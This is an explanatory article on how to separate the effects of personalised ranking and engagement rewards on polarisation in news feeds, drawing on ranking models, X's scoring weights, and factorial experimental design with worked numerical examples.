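# Separating the effects of personalised ranking and engagement rewards on polarisation in news feeds

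## Why personalisation and engagement rewards are hard to tell apart

A news feed is a list of articles, posts or videos that a website or app orders for its readers. Some feeds are chronological and show posts from the accounts a person follows, newest first. Most large platforms instead give each candidate item a score, based largely on what people have clicked, liked and shared, and list the highest-scoring items first. The order matters because people seldom read to the end. Instagram reported that in 2016 its users saw only 30% of the posts in their feeds, according to *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, a 2023 essay by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan for the Knight First Amendment Institute.

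Critics suspect that two features of ranked feeds, personalised ranking and engagement rewards, increase political polarisation. Personalised ranking orders items differently for different users or groups, according to what they or people like them have done. An engagement reward is extra ranking weight, beyond the weight of a click, that an item gets because users liked it, shared it or otherwise endorsed it. Engineers often count clicks and viewing time as engagement too, but the reward depends only on the active signals. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues, 2026) points out that platforms usually introduce the two features together. A researcher who finds that such a feed polarises its readers has therefore measured the combined effect of both.

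### How an item climbs a feed

The simplest ranked feed is a popularity list. Suppose a news site shows ten articles about one event, at first in random order and with no points. Each click adds one point to that article, and the site keeps re-sorting the list by points. Some readers also give the article they clicked a highlight, which is a like or a share.

One of the ten articles leans strongly to the right and starts in sixth place. By noon it has 8 clicks, 7 from right-leaning readers and 1 from a left-leaning reader, and 4 of the right-leaning readers have highlighted it. A centrist article has 12 clicks, 4 from right-leaning readers and 8 from left-leaning ones, and one highlight from a left-leaning reader. If the site counts only clicks, the centrist article leads 12 points to 8.

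If the site then adds an engagement reward of four extra points per highlight, the right-leaning article rises to 24 points (8 for clicks, 16 for highlights) and the centrist one reaches only 16. The right-leaning article takes the top place, where readers who arrive in the afternoon notice it first. They click it more than they would if it were in sixth place, a few of them highlight it, and its lead grows. This is the feedback loop, in which clicks and highlights change the ranking and the ranking changes what later readers click.

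Personalisation can move the same article up the ranking without any reward. Suppose the site goes back to counting only clicks, but ranks articles separately for each political side using only that side's clicks. The right-leaning article leads by 7 points to 4 among right-leaning readers and trails by 8 points to 1 among left-leaning readers.

| Feed | Leader for left-leaning readers | Leader for right-leaning readers |
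|---|---|---|
| One shared list, clicks only | Centrist article (12 to 8) | Centrist article (12 to 8) |
| One shared list, highlights rewarded | Right-leaning article (24 to 16) | Right-leaning article (24 to 16) |
| Separate lists, clicks only | Centrist article (8 to 1) | Right-leaning article (7 to 4) |
| Separate lists, highlights rewarded | Centrist article (12 to 1) | Right-leaning article (23 to 4) |

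A right-leaning reader sees the same article at the top of three of these four feeds and can't tell why from the screen. When personalisation and the engagement reward are both on, either alone would have put the article there. Only the left-leaning readers' feeds help identify the cause, because a reward on a shared list shows them the right-leaning article too, while separate lists keep it from them.

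### Each feature without the other

Real services have come close to each of the pure cases. A "most shared" box on a newspaper's website rewards engagement and shows everybody the same thing. The discussion site Reddit did this on a larger scale with its r/popular page. Heise's *More personalization* describes the page as a collection of the posts with the most likes, shown to visitors who have not logged in. The Express Tribune's *Reddit plans to retire r/popular in favor of personalized feeds* (2025) reports a complaint by Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, that r/popular mainly showed what the most active users favoured. That is a fair description of what an engagement reward does on a shared list. Huffman announced in December 2025 that Reddit would address the problem by phasing out the page as a default in favour of personalised feeds.

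The opposite case, a personalised list that gives likes and shares no weight, is common in news publishing. *RecSys Challenge 2024* (2024) describes a contest to produce such lists. Contestants received data from the Danish newspaper Ekstra Bladet, covering more than a million users, and had to rank the articles on a reader's screen by how likely that reader was to click on them. They could use the reader's past clicks, age and gender, the time of day, the device, and the articles themselves.

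Personalisation of this kind does not obviously narrow what people read. *Controlled Personalization in Legacy Media Online Services* (Holzleitner, Leitner and colleagues, 2025) reports a month-long test at the Norwegian newspaper Aftenposten, in which a personalised algorithm supplied 20% of the ranking score. Readers in the personalised condition clicked more, scrolled less and read a wider variety of articles, with less concentration on the most popular ones. The test shows why publishers want personalisation, but it cannot rule out a polarising effect, because a wider variety of articles is not necessarily a wider variety of political views.

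### Why platforms combine them

Personalised ranking and engagement rewards both increase the attention users give a platform. Another essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute explains that companies tune their feeds for session length, engagement and return visits because these measure the attention they can sell to advertisers. Holzleitner and colleagues describe an early trial on Google News, published in 2007, in which personalised recommendations had click rates 38% higher on average than a list of recently popular stories. In the economic model in *Ranking for Engagement* (Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio, 2025), users are more active when a platform gives highlights more weight, and personalising the ranking raises their activity further.

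The two are also hard to tell apart for a technical reason: large platforms no longer just count points, but predict what each reader will do and combine the prediction and the reward in one number. The "For You" feed on X, formerly Twitter, is the best documented example, because X has published much of its code. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) describes how the system gathers some 1,700 candidate posts, from accounts the reader follows and from others, and uses machine-learning models to predict how the reader will engage with each. Filters remove posts that are old, already seen or flagged as unsafe, and a last stage adds advertisements.

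The score is a weighted sum. For each kind of reaction, the software multiplies the probability that this reader will react in that way by a fixed weight, then adds up the results. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) reports that in the version X released in 2023, a reply had a weight of 13.5, a retweet 1.0 and a like 0.5. In August 2026, X published weights that cut the reply to 5.0 but kept the weighted sum. Li and Gao distinguish the probabilities, which are forecasts about readers, from the weights, which reflect the platform's judgement of what each reaction is worth.

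Personalisation enters through the probabilities and the engagement reward through the weights, but their effects are not entirely separate. Take a post that two readers are equally likely to like (10%), but that one has a 2% chance of replying to and the other a 0.5% chance. Ignoring all other reactions, the 2023 weights give it a score of 0.32 for the first reader and about 0.12 for the second, nearly a threefold difference. With a reply weight of 1, the scores would be 0.07 and 0.055, which are much closer even though the predictions are the same. On a feed of this type, changing the reward can therefore also change how much two people's lists differ.

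### What readers contribute

Personalised ranking and engagement rewards polarise readers only because of how readers behave. D'Ignazi and colleagues base their account of the feedback loop on three patterns of behaviour, all of which they also found in an experiment with 432 participants in the United States. First, readers tend to click items because they are higher in the list, which is known as position bias. Second, readers on the left and right click news that matches their own leaning more often than chance would predict. Third, people with extreme views like and share more of what they click than moderates do.

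The effect of personalisation depends on readers' preference for like-minded items. Once left-leaning readers stop influencing the list that right-leaning readers see, little remains to offset the right's preference for its own side. If readers had no such preference, the separate lists would be much the same apart from chance differences. The effect of the engagement reward depends on people with extreme views, who highlight more often and so earn more bonus points for the articles they choose. If everyone highlighted at the same rate, whatever the article, the reward would multiply all the scores by about the same amount and leave the order roughly unchanged. Position bias then enlarges any lead that either feature creates.

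A highlight is an imperfect sign of approval, however, and a reply is a worse one. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a study by Ziv Epstein and colleagues in which 715 X users were more likely to engage with content they disagreed with than with content they found palatable. The disagreement was about personal values, not party politics. Still, a platform that rewards angry replies may push an item towards people who dislike it, which could affect the distance between left and right differently from rewarding likes.

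### Polarisation of reading, opinions and feelings

"Polarisation" can refer to what people read, what they think or how they feel about their opponents. D'Ignazi and colleagues use two measures for reading. Audience polarisation is the average stance of the items that right-leaning users click minus the average stance of the items that left-leaning users click. Audience extremism is the average distance of clicked items from the political centre. The two measures can diverge. On their scale from −2 (extreme left) to +2 (extreme right), an audience in which everyone clicks extreme-right articles has an extremism of 2 and a polarisation of 0. If right-leaning users all click moderate-right articles and left-leaning users all click moderate-left ones, extremism is 1 and polarisation is 2.

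Polarisation of opinions means that people's positions move apart, for example on immigration or vaccination. Affective polarisation is how much more warmly people feel towards their own political side than towards the other. Someone could read one-sided news for a year without changing their opinions or coming to dislike anyone more, so evidence that a feed divides what people read doesn't prove that it polarises their opinions or feelings. D'Ignazi and colleagues therefore limit their claims to reading. They note that large experiments around the 2020 US election found strong effects of feed design on what people saw but limited short-run effects on attitudes. Germano and colleagues do report that survey respondents who relied on the internet for political information had more extreme positions and greater affective polarisation after Facebook's 2018 ranking update, but that update changed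 both personalisation and engagement rewards.

### Why the distinction matters for a remedy

Policies against polarising feeds tend to act on either personalisation or the engagement reward. Bekavac and Mayer explain that the European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer at least one feed option that does not rely on profiling. This addresses personalisation, but a platform could apparently comply by showing everyone the same list of most-liked posts, which would leave the engagement reward unchanged. Germano and colleagues instead propose an "engagement tax" that a platform would pay on each highlight. In their model, the tax lowers the most profitable weight to give highlights, and the platform remains free to personalise.

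Which remedy is worth adopting depends on which feature causes the polarisation and on what other problems one wants to fix. In the model of Germano and colleagues, both features raise polarisation, but personalisation has limited effects on misinformation, whereas a heavy weight on highlights makes misinformation worse. If this is right, a regulator worried about both problems would start with the engagement reward. If personalisation turned out to contribute little to polarisation, abolishing it would make readers' feeds less relevant with almost no benefit to them. A chronological feed avoids the choice by removing both features, but it also removes everything useful that ranking does.

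Adjusting the weights without knowing the mechanism is risky. Li and Gao simulated 2,083 alternative sets of weights for X's score and found that about three quarters widened the gap in exposure between low-credibility and high-credibility posts, which they had hoped to narrow. They studied misinformation, but the same could happen with polarisation.

If a feed with both personalised ranking and engagement rewards polarises what people read, published code will not show how much of the effect is due to each. Bekavac and Mayer traced X's 2025 release, some 615,000 lines, and found 13 places where the running system depends on a model, service, list or setting that the release does not contain. The parts that rank posts were among the hardest to inspect. Even complete code would show only how X scores a post, and the feedback loop also depends on readers. Experiments with readers have so far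 left a gap as well. D'Ignazi and colleagues had live participants use a feed with both features and a feed with neither, but simulated the cases in between.

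## Writing a ranking rule with a separate setting for each feature

To separate the effects of personalised ranking and engagement rewards, a researcher needs a feed in which either can change while the other stays fixed. X's scoring formula doesn't guarantee this, because changing the weight on a reaction can also change how much two readers' lists differ. D'Ignazi and colleagues use a simpler rule with a separate setting for each feature. The personalisation setting, λ (lambda), runs from 0, where everyone sees the same list, to 1, where each political group's list depends only on that group's behaviour. The engagement-reward setting, η (eta), is the number of extra points an item gains when a user highlights it.

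### How a user chooses an item

A list in the model holds ten news items about the same event, two for each political stance on a five-point scale: −2 for extreme left, −1 for moderate left, 0 for centre, 1 for moderate right and 2 for extreme right. Users have stances on the same scale. They arrive one at a time, and each clicks exactly one item.

Which item a user clicks depends on position and political preference. The model represents position bias with a number β (beta), which is at least 1. Moving an item up one place multiplies its attention weight by β, so an item in place r has a weight of β^(10 − r). D'Ignazi and colleagues later estimated β at 1.09, which gives the top item about 2.2 times the weight of the bottom one. They also tried modelling the decline in attention with a power law and reached the same conclusions.

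Political preference enters through a table of probabilities, C. For users of each stance, C gives the chance of clicking each stance of item if position made no difference. The model multiplies preference by attention weight, then divides by the total for the list so that the ten chances add up to 1:

> chance of clicking an item = β^(10 − r) × C ÷ (sum of β^(10 − r) × C over all ten items)

Suppose that, if position made no difference, moderate-left users would choose moderate-left items 30% of the time and centrist items 25% of the time. A moderate-left item is then 1.2 times as attractive to them as a centrist one, which is enough to make up for being about two places lower in the list. If the moderate-left item is one place below the centrist item, these users are still more likely to click it. If it is five places below, they are 78% as likely to click it as the centrist one. A modest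 position bias is therefore enough for the ranking to override a mild preference.

After clicking an item, the user may highlight it. Liking and sharing the same article counts as one highlight. A second table, H, gives the chance of a highlight for each combination of user stance and item stance. A researcher can fill in H with measured rates, or with invented ones to test scenarios such as everyone highlighting equally often.

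### How one click changes three lists

The model divides users into a left group (stances −2 and −1), a centre group (0) and a right group (1 and 2). Each group has its own list, with a separate points total for every item. All totals start at zero and the items start in random order. When a user clicks an item, that item gains points in each list:

> points added = (1 for a plain click, 1 + η for a highlighted one) × (1 in the list of the user's own group, 1 − λ in the other lists)

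The other nine items gain nothing. The lists then re-sort, highest total first, and the next user arrives.

Suppose η is 100 and a left-leaning user clicks and highlights an item. The item gains 101 points in the left group's list, whatever the value of λ. What it gains in the other two lists depends on λ:

| λ | Left list | Centre list | Right list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 101 | 101 | 101 |
| 0.5 | 101 | 50.5 | 50.5 |
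| 1 | 101 | 0 | 0 |

A plain click from the same user would add 1 point to the left list and 1, 0.5 or 0 points to each of the others.

At λ = 0, every click adds the same points to all three lists, so they stay identical whatever the value of η. At η = 0, highlights do not affect the order, whatever the value of λ. A researcher can therefore produce a feed with either feature alone, both or neither by setting λ to 0 or 1 and η to 0 or 100.

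Although each setting can be changed independently, the effect of one may depend on the value of the other. At λ = 1, raising η makes each group's list follow that group's own highlights, which may push the lists further apart. When the groups share one list, raising η cannot make their lists differ. A researcher can use the rule to measure this interaction, but not to remove it.

Intermediate values of λ personalise less than they might seem to. If the three groups are equally large and active, a group's own members supply a third of the points in its list at λ = 0, half at λ = 0.5 and 83% at λ = 0.9. Personalisation also means that fewer users contribute to each list. At λ = 1, a run of 250 users gives each group's list only about 80 clicks, so a few chance early clicks matter more, and some of the difference between separate lists will be due to chance.

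The rule is much simpler than a commercial feed's. Points never expire, no new items arrive, and the software makes no predictions about individual users. Two right-leaning users who arrived at the same moment would see the same list, even if one had read only about vaccines and the other only about immigration.

### What a reward of 100 does

On a shared list, an item's total is its number of clicks plus η times its number of highlights. Raising η changes the order only when it makes one item overtake another. In the ten-article example, the right-leaning article had four fewer clicks than the centrist one but three more highlights, so it takes the lead once η exceeds 4/3 and stays ahead of the centrist article at any larger η.

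At η = 100, almost all such overtaking has already happened. An item with a single highlighted click has 101 points, so an item without highlights needs 102 clicks to pass it. Each run that D'Ignazi and colleagues studied, from a ranking's random start to its end, had only about 250 clicks for ten items, or 25 per item on average. Users highlighted 30% to 50% of what they clicked. Even at 30%, the chance of 102 clicks in a row without a highlight is less than one in a quadrillion.

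An item with more highlights than another ranks above it unless the other has at least 100 more clicks. The rule is therefore close to ranking by highlights and using clicks to break ties. Clicks also affect the ranking indirectly, because a user has to click an item before highlighting it. An item can have more highlights than others because a larger share of its readers highlight it or because it has more readers.

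D'Ignazi and colleagues aptly call this setting a "full" highlight reward. If users highlight 40% of their clicks, highlights supply half of all points at η = 2.5, 80% at η = 10 and 98% at η = 100. Comparing η = 0 with η = 100 tests whether ranking by highlights differs from ranking by clicks. It does not show what a moderate reward would do, so a researcher interested in that should include several values below 10.

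### The theory behind the rule

D'Ignazi and colleagues adapted their rule from the economic model of Germano and colleagues, who worked out mathematically what people would click in the long run. That model concerns a question with a true answer, such as the net benefit of a vaccine, and represents the answer as a point on a line. Users' opinions and the claims in news items follow bell curves centred on that point, so most are fairly close to the truth. A benchmark divides the line into left and right, and in the main version of the model it is the same point as the true answer.

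Before clicking, users can see only which side of the benchmark an item is on, and most prefer items on their own side. After clicking, they learn the item's exact position. They highlight it only if it is within half a standard deviation of their own opinion, and even then only some do. The proportion willing to highlight grows with distance from the benchmark. In the simplest version of the formula, it is zero at the benchmark, 39% at one standard deviation and 86% at two.

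These assumptions determine μ(y), the expected number of highlights per click for an item at position y. The curve has two humps because the share of users who highlight rises from a small minority near the centre to a majority at the far extremes, while the number of users falls. With the simplest formula, willing highlighters are most numerous about 1.2 standard deviations from the centre on each side.

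Before the order of the list has any influence, a click on an item at y brings it 1 + ημ(y) points on average. In a list of M items, its expected share of all points is

> π(y) = (1 + ημ(y)) ÷ [M(1 + ημ̄) + η(μ(y) − μ̄)]

where μ̄ is the average of μ over all items. The central result, which Germano and colleagues call the limit clicking distribution, is

> CL(y) ≈ Λ(π(y)) × f(y)

Here f(y) is how common items are at y, and Λ increases linearly with π, more steeply when position bias is stronger. Clicks therefore follow the supply of items, with an upward adjustment for items expected to be popular.

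If η is 0, every item has the same expected share, 1/M, and clicks have a single peak at the truth. As η grows, the share rises for items with an above-average μ and falls for the rest. Clicks move from the centre towards the two humps. Germano and colleagues conclude that a higher η increases engagement, misinformation and polarisation, provided the items are no more spread out than the users' opinions.

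Engagement in this model is the total number of clicks and highlights. Each user clicks once, so only more highlights can increase engagement. The reward does this by moving clicks towards items that attract more highlights per click.

Misinformation is the average distance of clicked items from the truth, and it rises because the humps lie away from the truth. When the truth is at the political midpoint, this equals audience extremism, so the result depends on assuming that moderate items are the accurate ones. Germano and colleagues also consider a case in which the truth lies far to one side of the benchmark. The users closest to the truth are then among the most eager to highlight, and a higher reward can reduce misinformation.

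A reward on a shared list increases polarisation without strengthening anyone's preference for their own side. It moves more extreme items to the top on both sides, so users who choose their own side as often as before read items that are further apart. In simulations by Germano and colleagues, raising η from 0 to 100 increased average polarisation from 1.8 to 2.8 and misinformation from 2.4 to 3.6. Both grew by roughly half, as one would expect if the reward makes the clicked items more extreme without changing which side people choose.

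Germano and colleagues also give a shorter formula, in which clicks are proportional to (1 + ημ(y)) × f(y). It omits the constant part of Λ and so exaggerates the effect of a large reward. In the published model, an item at the top of the list attracts less than twice as many clicks as it would at the bottom, so items without highlights keep a good part of their audience however large η becomes.

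### When a reward brings readers closer together

The effects on polarisation and misinformation reverse if extreme and moderate users are equally willing to highlight. In the simulations of this case, raising η from 0 to 100 reduced polarisation from 1.8 to 1.3 and misinformation from 2.4 to 1.7, while engagement still rose.

This happens because users still highlight only items close to their own opinion, and most opinions are near the centre. Central items therefore collect the most highlights, and a larger reward moves them up the list. The reward would have no effect if users highlighted all items at the same rate. Germano and colleagues expect the reversal for non-political subjects such as entertainment, where strong political views give people no special reason to share.

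It also requires most users to be in the middle. In the study by D'Ignazi and colleagues, participants placed themselves mainly towards the extremes on the topics, so the centre would not have had the same advantage even if everyone had been equally willing to highlight. To predict the direction of η's effect, a researcher needs to know where users stand, which of them highlight items, and how close an item must be to their own view before they highlight it.

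### Why personalisation acts differently

Germano and colleagues extend their model with two lists, one for the left and one for the right, and the same λ. They find that raising λ increases polarisation at any value of η, whether or not extreme users highlight more. As the lists separate, items from each side rise in that side's list, and users click on items from their own side more often. This effect requires only a preference for like-minded items and some position bias.

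Giving each side its own list barely changes misinformation, because the clicks an item loses from one side are mostly replaced by clicks from the other. For example, one item might be one point to the left of the truth and another one point to the right, with 100 readers on each side. With a shared list, 60 readers from each side click their own side's item and 40 click the other. With separate lists, the split is 80 to 20. The gap between the average stances that the two groups click grows from 0.4 to 1.2, but each item still gets 100 clicks, and every click is still one point from the truth. Germano and colleagues argue for this result from symmetry but do not prove it as a separate proposition.

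Engagement rises with λ because users see more items close to their own opinion near the top, and those are the items they are willing to highlight. The predictions are therefore:

| Change in the ranking rule | Engagement | Polarisation | Misinformation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher η, extreme users highlight more | Rises | Rises | Rises |
| Higher η, all users equally willing to highlight | Rises | Falls | Falls |
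| Higher λ, in either case | Rises | Rises | Barely changes |

The last prediction only partly carries over to the model with five stances. In the simulations of D'Ignazi and colleagues, extremism rose with λ, although the prediction suggests it should stay the same, since misinformation and extremism are the same quantity when the truth is in the middle. Extremism probably rose because their lists contain centrist items, whereas every item in the two-sided model belongs to the left or the right. When left and right stop sharing a list, both can move their clicks from the centre to their own side, and those clicks do not cancel out.

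According to the theory, a platform that aims only to maximise engagement would choose full personalisation and the largest possible reward. If reducing polarisation and misinformation matters most, the best choice is λ = 0 with no reward, or with a very large reward if all users are equally willing to highlight.

Germano and colleagues expect the platform to lower η as the engagement tax rises, but their model implies a more abrupt response. The platform's gain is total engagement minus the tax, τ (tau), on each highlight. Because the number of clicks is fixed, this is a constant plus (1 − τ) times the number of highlights. More highlights therefore increase the gain while τ is below 1, so the platform keeps the largest reward, but they reduce it once τ is above 1, so the platform drops the reward altogether. To produce a gradual response, the model would need η to affect the platform's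 gain in some other way, such as by making users visit less often when the feed suits them less.

### The assumption that rank follows popularity in a straight line

All of these formal results rest on one approximation. Germano and colleagues assume that, over many runs, an item's average rank falls in a straight line as its expected popularity rises:

> r(y) ≈ ζ₀ − ζ₁ × π(y)

The two constants, ζ₀ and ζ₁ (zeta), are the line's starting point and slope. Assuming a straight line avoids a difficult calculation, because early clicks influence later ones and the same users and items can produce different rankings in different runs. Germano and colleagues describe the exact distribution of long-run rankings as an open problem for more than two items, even without highlights. The straight line is exact for two items, but for longer lists they rely on simulations with 20 items and 5,000 users,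 repeated 1,000 times, in which average ranks lay close to a line.

The formula for the limit clicking distribution uses the line to turn popularity into clicks. The results for η and λ depend on that formula, so they are proofs about an approximation to the feed. If the true relation were curved but still falling, items with more expected highlights would still rank higher on average. The results would probably still give the right directions for the effects, but the sizes could be wrong.

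The proofs treat the slope as constant while η changes, but in the 2025 working paper by Germano and colleagues, the fitted slope was about 33 at η = 1, 273 at η = 20 and 322 at η = 100. A steeper line makes rank respond more strongly to popularity, so allowing for the change would probably strengthen the predicted effects of η. D'Ignazi and colleagues simulate the clicks and updates directly, so they do not need the straight line. This makes their simulations a useful check on the theory, although their users and items also differ from those in the theory.

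### Converting between versions of the model

The working paper defines λ the other way round from the rule described here. In it, λ is the weight that a group's list gives to the other group's clicks, so 1 means a shared list and 0 means separate lists. The λ used here equals 1 minus the working paper's λ. The working paper's statement that a lower λ increases engagement and polarisation therefore means that more personalisation increases both. Its best setting for a society worried about polarisation and misinformation, η = 0 and λ = 1, becomes η = 0 and λ = 0 here.

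The version that Germano and colleagues published in the *Journal of Public Economics* in 2026 defines λ in the same direction as D'Ignazi and colleagues, but two phrases from the old version remain. One passage attributes less similar rankings to a decrease in λ, which should be an increase, and one proof describes a single shared ranking as the case λ = 1, which should be λ = 0. The formulas are a safer guide than the wording. If the other group's clicks have a weight of 1 − λ, a higher λ means more personalisation.

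Values of β also need converting. D'Ignazi and colleagues define β as the effect of moving up one place. In the published theory, the exponent is divided by the number of items, so β is roughly the effect of moving from the bottom of the list to the top. An estimate of 1.09 per place in a list of ten corresponds to about 2.4 on the published scale, somewhat above the range of 1 to 2 that Germano and colleagues assume. Their approximation is therefore less accurate for the position bias that D'Ignazi and colleagues measured.

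The two studies also calculate polarisation differently. Germano and colleagues divide by the total number of users, so with two equal groups their score is half the difference between the groups' averages. D'Ignazi and colleagues use the whole difference. Even if both studies measured stance on the same scale, a polarisation of 1 in the theory would therefore correspond to an audience polarisation of 2.

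## Choosing the conditions to compare and the outcomes to measure

The smallest study that can separate the effects of personalised ranking and an engagement reward is a two-by-two factorial design, with four conditions: neither feature, personalisation only, the reward only, and both. In the ranking rule of D'Ignazi and colleagues, these conditions combine λ = 0 or 1 with η = 0 or 100. All four should use the same articles, mix of users, run length and method of choosing a random starting order.

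Northcott (2008), in *Can ANOVA Measure Causal Strength?*, defines the strength of a cause as the level of the outcome with the cause minus its level with a stated alternative, under the same background conditions. Someone who fertilises a plant and moves it to richer soil on the same day learns only the combined effect of the two changes. On a feed, the engagement reward is part of the background conditions for personalisation, and vice versa. Each feature therefore has two effects, one with the other feature off and one with it on.

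### Main effects and the interaction

Let N be the average outcome with neither personalisation nor the engagement reward, P with personalisation only, E with the engagement reward only, and B with both. The table gives invented averages of audience polarisation over many runs.

| Invented data | No reward (η = 0) | Reward (η = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| One shared ranking (λ = 0) | N = 1.0 | E = 1.2 |
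| Separate rankings (λ = 1) | P = 1.6 | B = 2.0 |

Personalisation adds 0.6 without the reward and 0.8 with it. The reward adds 0.2 on a shared ranking and 0.4 on separate ones. A main effect is the average of a feature's two effects, and the interaction is the difference between them:

> main effect of personalisation = [(P − N) + (B − E)] ÷ 2 = (0.6 + 0.8) ÷ 2 = 0.7
>
> main effect of the reward = [(E − N) + (B − P)] ÷ 2 = (0.2 + 0.4) ÷ 2 = 0.3
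>
> interaction = B − P − E + N = 2.0 − 1.6 − 1.2 + 1.0 = 0.2

The interaction is the same whichever feature one starts from. Here it is positive, so each feature adds more polarisation when the other is on.

Weighting the two effects equally is a convention that does not suit every purpose. Zhao and Ding (2021), in *Regression-based causal inference with factorial experiments*, prove that shifting the weights changes a main effect by the size of the shift times the interaction, so the weights matter whenever there is an interaction. If a platform has both features and will keep its reward, a regulator needs the effect of personalisation with the reward on. Abolishing personalisation would then lower polarisation by 0.8, rather than by the equally weighted average of 0.7. Abolishing only the reward would lower it by 0.4, and abolishing both would lower it by 1.0, which is less than the sum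 of the separate reductions, 1.2.

Published regression tables are easy to misread because the coefficients depend on how the features are coded. If a researcher codes each feature as 0 or 1 and includes their product, the coefficient for personalisation is its effect without the reward, 0.6, rather than its main effect. If the codes are −1 and +1, Zhao and Ding show that the coefficient is half the main effect, so the coefficient here would be 0.35. Definitions of the interaction also vary. *Causal inference from 2ᵏ factorial designs using the potential outcomes model* (2012) defines every effect as the average of one half of the conditions minus the average of the other half, which would make the interaction 0.1 instead of 0.2.

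The interaction also depends on whether effects are measured as differences or percentages. Personalisation raises polarisation by 60% without the reward and by 67% with it, so the interaction is very small in percentage terms. If the feed with both features had scored 1.92, the percentages would have been equal but the differences (0.6 and 0.72) would not. Differences are safer for audience polarisation because percentages make no sense when it is zero or negative.

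### What a comparison of "neither" with "both" leaves open

Suppose a researcher runs only "neither" and "both", the two conditions that D'Ignazi and colleagues tested on live participants, and gets the invented averages of 1.0 and 2.0. The two main effects always add up to B − N, so the researcher knows that they total 1.0. The data say nothing about how that total divides. All of these results would fit:

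| Personalisation only (P) | Reward only (E) | Main effect of personalisation | Main effect of reward | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 1.2 | 1.6 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| 1.9 | 0.7 | 1.1 | −0.1 | 0.4 |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1.0 |

The last two rows have identical main effects but support opposite policies. If each feature alone leaves polarisation at 1.0, only the combination does harm, so removing either feature solves the whole problem. If each feature alone raises polarisation to 2.0, removing just one achieves nothing. Readers can't tell these cases apart from the main effects alone; they also need the interaction or the four averages.

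Adding a third condition is not enough to establish how much each feature contributes. In the original invented data, a researcher who adds "personalisation only" will find that polarisation rises by 0.6 with personalisation and by another 0.4 when the reward is added, and may report a 60–40 split. A colleague who adds "reward only" instead will find a rise of 0.2 from the reward and another 0.8 when personalisation is added, and may report 80–20 for the same feed. Both have measured correctly, but their splits differ because each attributes the whole interaction to the feature added second.

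In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, first published in 1974, the geneticist Lewontin (2006) explains why a better method of dividing credit cannot settle such a dispute. If two men both lay bricks, we can measure their contributions by counting the bricks each laid, but if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, it is absurd to compare the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks. The same problem applies to a claim that personalisation causes 70% of a feed's polarisation. In the invented data, 0.2 of the rise of 1.0 appears only when both features are on, and equal weighting simply assigns half of that 0.2 to each feature.

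Analysis of variance, a standard method for dividing up variation, would instead attribute 83% of the variation between the four averages to personalisation, 15% to the reward and 2% to the interaction. It squares the effects, which exaggerates the difference between them. The four averages are more useful than any of these percentages.

### The range of each setting

λ has a natural maximum of 1, but η has no maximum. The question of which feature is stronger therefore has no answer until someone says how far each setting moves.

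Northcott uses invented data on a farmer who can improve either fertiliser or plant breed to show that neither factor is stronger in general. One change of fertiliser adds 7.5 units to average plant height, and one change of breed adds 2.5. But a smaller change of fertiliser adds only 3 units, and a complete switch to the best breed adds 5. To choose between them, the farmer needs to know which upgrades the same money would buy.

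D'Ignazi and colleagues conclude from their simulations that personalisation has a stronger effect than the reward. They compare λ = 0 with λ = 1 and η = 0 with η = 100. These are reasonable extremes to compare, because raising η beyond 100 would change little. But the comparison does not show that a platform with both features would gain more from a small cut in λ than from a small cut in η.

One could match the steps in λ and η by their effect on the points. With three equal groups, lowering λ from 1 to 0.9 raises the share of a list's points that comes from other groups from zero to 17%. If users highlight 40% of their clicks, lowering η from 100 to 10 raises the share that does not come from the reward from 2% to 20%. These increases are similar, but a point may not have the same effect on polarisation in both cases. A better match, as with the farmer's budget, is to find a cut in λ and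 a cut in η that reduce the platform's highlights by the same number, and then see which lowers polarisation more.

However the conditions are matched, four of them cover only two values each of λ and η. Lewontin recommends studying the whole relation between causes and outcome, and describes cases in which neither cause matters much within a middle range but both matter outside it. For a feed, this means simulating a grid of λ and η values and publishing the outcome for each pair. A grid is seldom feasible in experiments with people, so their settings should be close to those a platform might choose.

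### Separate rankings learn from fewer users

Turning on personalisation changes two things at once. It groups like-minded people, and it reduces the number of people who influence each ranking, from 250 to about 80 in a run with three equal groups. The reward makes the second change more of a problem because the order then depends mainly on highlights, which are scarcer than clicks. If users highlight 40% of their clicks, a shared list of ten articles gets about 100 highlights, while each group's separate list gets just over 30. With only about three highlights per article, much of the order is due to chance.

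Chance differences between the lists tend to cancel when a researcher averages a signed measure over many runs, but not when the measure drops the sign. Chance gaps of +0.3 and −0.3 average zero, but their absolute values average 0.3. The polarisation index of Germano and colleagues takes an absolute value, so noise alone can raise it when the true gap is small. A signed measure is safer, but having few clicks can still affect it, because the ranking then stays closer to its random starting order and is slower to promote the articles that most readers prefer.

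A random-group control separates the effect of learning from fewer people from the effect of learning from like-minded people. The researcher divides users at random into groups of the same sizes as the political groups and gives each random group a ranking that learns only from its members. Each ranking then learns from as few people as under personalisation, but those people are no longer like-minded. The researcher still calculates audience polarisation from users' politics, not from their random groups.

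Suppose, again with invented numbers, that audience polarisation without the reward is 1.0 on a shared ranking, 1.1 with random groups and 1.6 with political groups. Of the 0.6 that personalisation adds, 0.1 comes from splitting the audience and 0.5 from grouping like-minded people. The study should include the random-group control at both values of η, which makes six conditions. Otherwise the extra noise that the reward brings to small groups could be mistaken for an interaction. In small runs, giving each random group exactly the same political mix also helps, because a purely random draw can produce a politically unbalanced group.

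*Measuring Personalization of Web Search* (2017) describes a similar control, in which two accounts with identical settings performed identical searches at the same time. Any difference between their results was noise, which gave a baseline for judging the differences between accounts that were not identical.

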